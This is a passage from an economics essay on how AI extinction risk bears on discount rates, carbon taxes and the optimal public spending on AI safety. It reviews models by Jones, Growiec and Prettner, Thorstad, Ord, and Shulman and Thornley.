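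A yearly risk would lower the optimal carbon tax more than a one-off risk would. Karp reports that in one set of Nordhaus's results, raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% cut the optimal tax from $102 to $42 per ton of carbon. Interpolating between those figures gives a tax of roughly $70 if 0.53 percentage points are added to Stern's δ. A one-off 10% risk would leave the tax at about $92 or more.

Even with the full increase in the carbon tax from $42 to $102, income per person at the time fell only from $6,801 to $6,799, or by about $15 billion a year worldwide. On those figures, a government that lowered its carbon tax because of a one-off AI risk would free very little money for other uses.

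The AI risk also reduces the value of most other things the government could buy. A new railway or university is as useless as a flood barrier if nobody is alive, so the ranking of these projects hardly changes if their benefits arrive after the danger. The risk does favour spending on people alive today over all long-term investment, but a government can pay for climate policy without reducing today's consumption. Nordhaus considered a plan that does this by moving investment from buildings and equipment into cutting emissions. Under such a plan, a one-off AI risk gives almost no reason to spend less on climate. Spending to make AI safer is different because it raises the chance that people will be alive to benefit from any of these projects.

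## Whether the risk is a reason to spend on reducing it

Suppose a government is considering a research programme that would make advanced AI less likely to end humanity. An analyst who treats the AI risk as fixed and adds it to the discount rate will leave out the programme's benefit, which is to make humanity's survival more likely. The analyst will find only a cost, because the programme doesn't make anyone richer in the futures where humanity survives. Changing the discount rate won't correct this, because the calculated benefit is zero whatever the rate.

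### The benefit that a discount rate leaves out

Stern's exogeneity condition gives no value to making survival more likely. Aurélie Méjean and her co-authors include that value when they assess climate policy. In their formula, extinction risk enters the discount rate, and lowering that risk counts as a separate benefit of a policy.

To value survival as a separate benefit, an economist needs to know how good it is to be alive at all. The Ramsey formula doesn't require this, because discounting a future dollar depends on how much an extra dollar adds to someone's wellbeing. Governments already put a price on survival when they judge road safety or pollution rules, using the value of a statistical life. This is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. In US policy it is about $10 million.

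### Jones's estimate

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that people will build advanced AI and that it brings a single risk of extinction, p, at the end of a period of about ten years. During that period, society can spend part of its income on lowering p. It should keep spending until one more dollar costs as much wellbeing today as it saves in expected future life, which gives the condition:

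s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × p × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

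In the full model, effectiveness depends on how much society spends. The baseline risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Doubling the initial risk raises the share to 23.2%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these calculations.

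Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from zero to 2% and the avoidable portion of that risk from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, either because the risk is very small or because spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

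These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8% of average consumption for ten years comes to about $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year.

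If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar at the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%. The optimal share of GDP is 8.3% for a 5% risk, the AI researchers' median, and 15.8% for a 10% risk, Ord's estimate. Ord's estimate covers a century, however, so the 15.8% applies only if all of that risk falls within the next decade. Counting the cost over all ten years also lowers the 8.1% average and makes zero the best choice in more than 33% of the simulations.

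Jones considers a case where society also values one future generation, the same size as the present one. This triples what society stands to lose. With all ten years of cost included and the baseline risk of 1%, society should then spend about 2.7% of GDP.

Jones's model accounts for other extinction risks in its discount factor, much as Stern's method does. These risks make little difference, because most of the life years at stake fall within the next few decades. A separate extinction risk of 0.1% a year would reduce the value of those life years by about 2.5%, and one of 0.53% a year would reduce it by about 12%.

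In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned whether safety spending is a separate choice from AI development. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI. This is a serious problem for the estimate. If a safety rule delays a useful system by a year, the main loss is a year without the system, which safety budgets don't include.

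Lashkari also doubted Jones's comparison with Covid-19, in which the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. People could see what Covid did and what the response cost, while the danger from AI is more speculative and the benefits of spending to reduce it are less clear. Surveys of AI experts are a weak basis for p because experts can be overconfident and their answers depend on how questions are framed. But this uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour spending less. A planner who prepares for the worst plausible probability, a possibility Lashkari raised, would spend more.

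### The paradox of doom

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that a greater risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. In their model, a planner with a constant population and no other reason for impatience multiplies next year's wellbeing by 1 − M, where M is the yearly risk of extinction. Individual deaths don't affect this factor because births replace the people who die, but the planner discounts for extinction risk in full because nobody would replace humanity. If M rises from 0.1% to 1%, the weight on wellbeing fifty years from now falls from 95% to 61%.

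This argument is sound for investments that leave M unchanged. Growiec and Prettner extend it to investments in preventing extinction, but their model doesn't include the choice to make such investments. They allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk. Since nobody would propose a safety measure without believing it would lower the risk, the exception covers nearly every case the paradox is supposed to explain.

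The paradox also doesn't explain past neglect of extinction risk well. Growiec and Prettner observe that governments behave as if M were close to zero. If so, the risk hasn't made them impatient, and they must be neglecting it for some other reason.

In separate work, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that very large spending on safety would be justified. With η at 1, a pure time discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance that AI causes immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because growth that fast would bring consumption back to today's level in about seven years. The figure is the most a planner would pay to remove the whole risk, and it doesn't show how much safety a given budget can buy.

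The paradox matters little when a policy does lower the risk. Growiec and Prettner add any extinction risk from causes other than AI to the pure time discount rate. Raising that rate from 3% to 5% lowers the planner's payment only from 87.5% of consumption to 81%. Most of the case for AI safety would therefore remain even with a background risk of 2% a year, twenty times Stern's figure.

### When more danger makes prevention less valuable

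One version of the paradox survives these objections. It comes from a model in *High risk, low reward*, by David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that existential risk will fall. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, counting that century and all the later ones humanity can expect.

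A policy that cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. If the future is worth v/r once we survive, the policy is worth f × r × v/r = fv. The risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%. A higher r means there is more danger to remove now but less future to save.

The result is different if the policy cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A one-point cut is worth 0.01v/r, which falls as the risk rises. The table compares this with a one-off danger, where the risk drops to 0.1% per century if humanity survives this century.

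| Risk this century | Value of cutting the risk by a tenth | Value of cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, lasting | 0.1v | 0.5v |
| 20%, lasting | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 2%, one-off | 2v | 10v |
| 20%, one-off | 20v | 10v |

Greater danger makes a cut of one percentage point less valuable only if the risk is lasting. If the risk is one-off, a one-point cut is worth the same however great the danger is, and cutting the risk by a tenth is worth more when the danger is greater. A planner who thinks a 20% risk is equally likely to be lasting or one-off should value a one-point cut at about 5v, almost all of it from the one-off case. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which is one of the main reasons to expect the risk to be one-off.

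The paradox also requires that removing a percentage point of risk costs about the same whether the risk is large or small. *High risk, low reward* suggests that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, but a large danger that few people have worked on may offer some cheap improvements. Jones assumes that a given amount of money removes the same fraction of the avoidable risk, however large that risk is, so the paradox doesn't arise.

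Even when both conditions hold, prevention can be worth a lot. At a lasting risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, or five years of wellbeing for everyone alive. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, far above that of other good causes. The model is a strong objection to that claim if the risk is lasting, but Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today might still justify some of the spending.

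### Accepting the risk in exchange for growth

A society could also avoid the danger by not building advanced AI, but it would lose the benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. How long society should use it depends on η but not on the discount rate. With η at 1, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for incomes 55 times as high. With η at 2, extra income loses its value faster, so society should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk.

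Ord showed why, and found that the result holds much more widely. Let V be the discounted value of the future without the technology. Suppose the technology multiplies wellbeing at every later date by k, and humanity survives its introduction with probability s. Taking the gamble is worth s × k × V and declining it is worth V, so society should accept if s is greater than 1/k. V cancels, so the discount rate used to calculate it doesn't affect the decision. A technology that doubles wellbeing forever would justify a risk of up to 50%, and one that makes life ten times better would justify a risk of up to 90%.

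The cancellation holds only if all the added risk comes at the start, wellbeing rises by the same proportion at every date, and the choice doesn't affect population or later extinction risk. Ord points out that few people worried about AI want to give it up forever, and most want to develop it more slowly and carefully. The discount rate does matter when a government weighs years of delay against a lower risk.

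For example, suppose AI would double wellbeing forever but has a 10% chance of causing extinction when it arrives, and a ten-year delay would make it safer. If the planner discounts wellbeing at Stern's 0.1% a year, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI to 9.6% or less. If other dangers add a lasting hazard of 0.53% a year, the delay has to lower the risk from AI to 7.4% or less. A high lasting risk from other sources is therefore a reason to be less willing to wait for the benefits of AI.

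Discounting also matters in a more detailed model in the same paper by Jones, where incomes grow 2% a year even without AI. With η at 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it. AI that brought unlimited consumption at once would mostly get them there sooner. Jones finds that this gain justifies a risk of up to 7.1%, or 3.1% if society gives more weight to the distant future. If AI also halves death rates, giving the future that extra weight instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives keep adding wellbeing far into the future.

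The choice of η can matter much more than the pure time discount rate. With AI growth of 30% a year and a pure time discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if η is 1, but only 0.28% if η is 1.5. At the higher η, the limit stays between 0.2% and 0.3% for discount rates from 1% to 5%.

### Whether the money must come from climate budgets

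Governments can reduce the risk for less than a tenth of GDP. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

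Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Even at a discount rate of 7%, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test. Adding 0.53 percentage points to the discount rate to account for AI risk would lower this to about $615 billion. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life years saved would go to Americans alive today.

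The argument's weak point is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low figure that the package should plausibly achieve. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the AI portion would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. The spending would still pass a cost-benefit test if the estimated reduction were too high by a large factor.

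A programme of $1 billion a year would be far larger than the roughly $50 million that Growiec and Prettner cite for worldwide spending in 2020, but small compared with climate budgets. Lashkari put US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at roughly 0.6% to 1.2%. If that is a share of GDP, it amounts to at least $170 billion a year, and the AI programme would cost less than 1% of it. But if Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP were right, cancelling every climate project would pay for less than a tenth of the spending required.

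If AI safety and a climate project both pass a cost-benefit test, a government that can tax or borrow has a reason to fund both. If its total budget is fixed, it should take the money from whatever does the least good per dollar, which might be a climate project, a road or a subsidy. A one-off AI risk hardly changes how long-term projects rank against one another.

The money could also come from the industry that creates the risk. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. AI companies endanger everyone else and have too little reason to reduce the danger themselves. Besides raising money, the tax would discourage some of the activity that creates the danger.

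Successful safety work would also make climate spending more valuable. In the earlier example of a project that prevents damage in fifty years, a one-off AI risk of 10% lowered the benefit from 124 to 112. If safety research halved that risk, the benefit would rise to 118.
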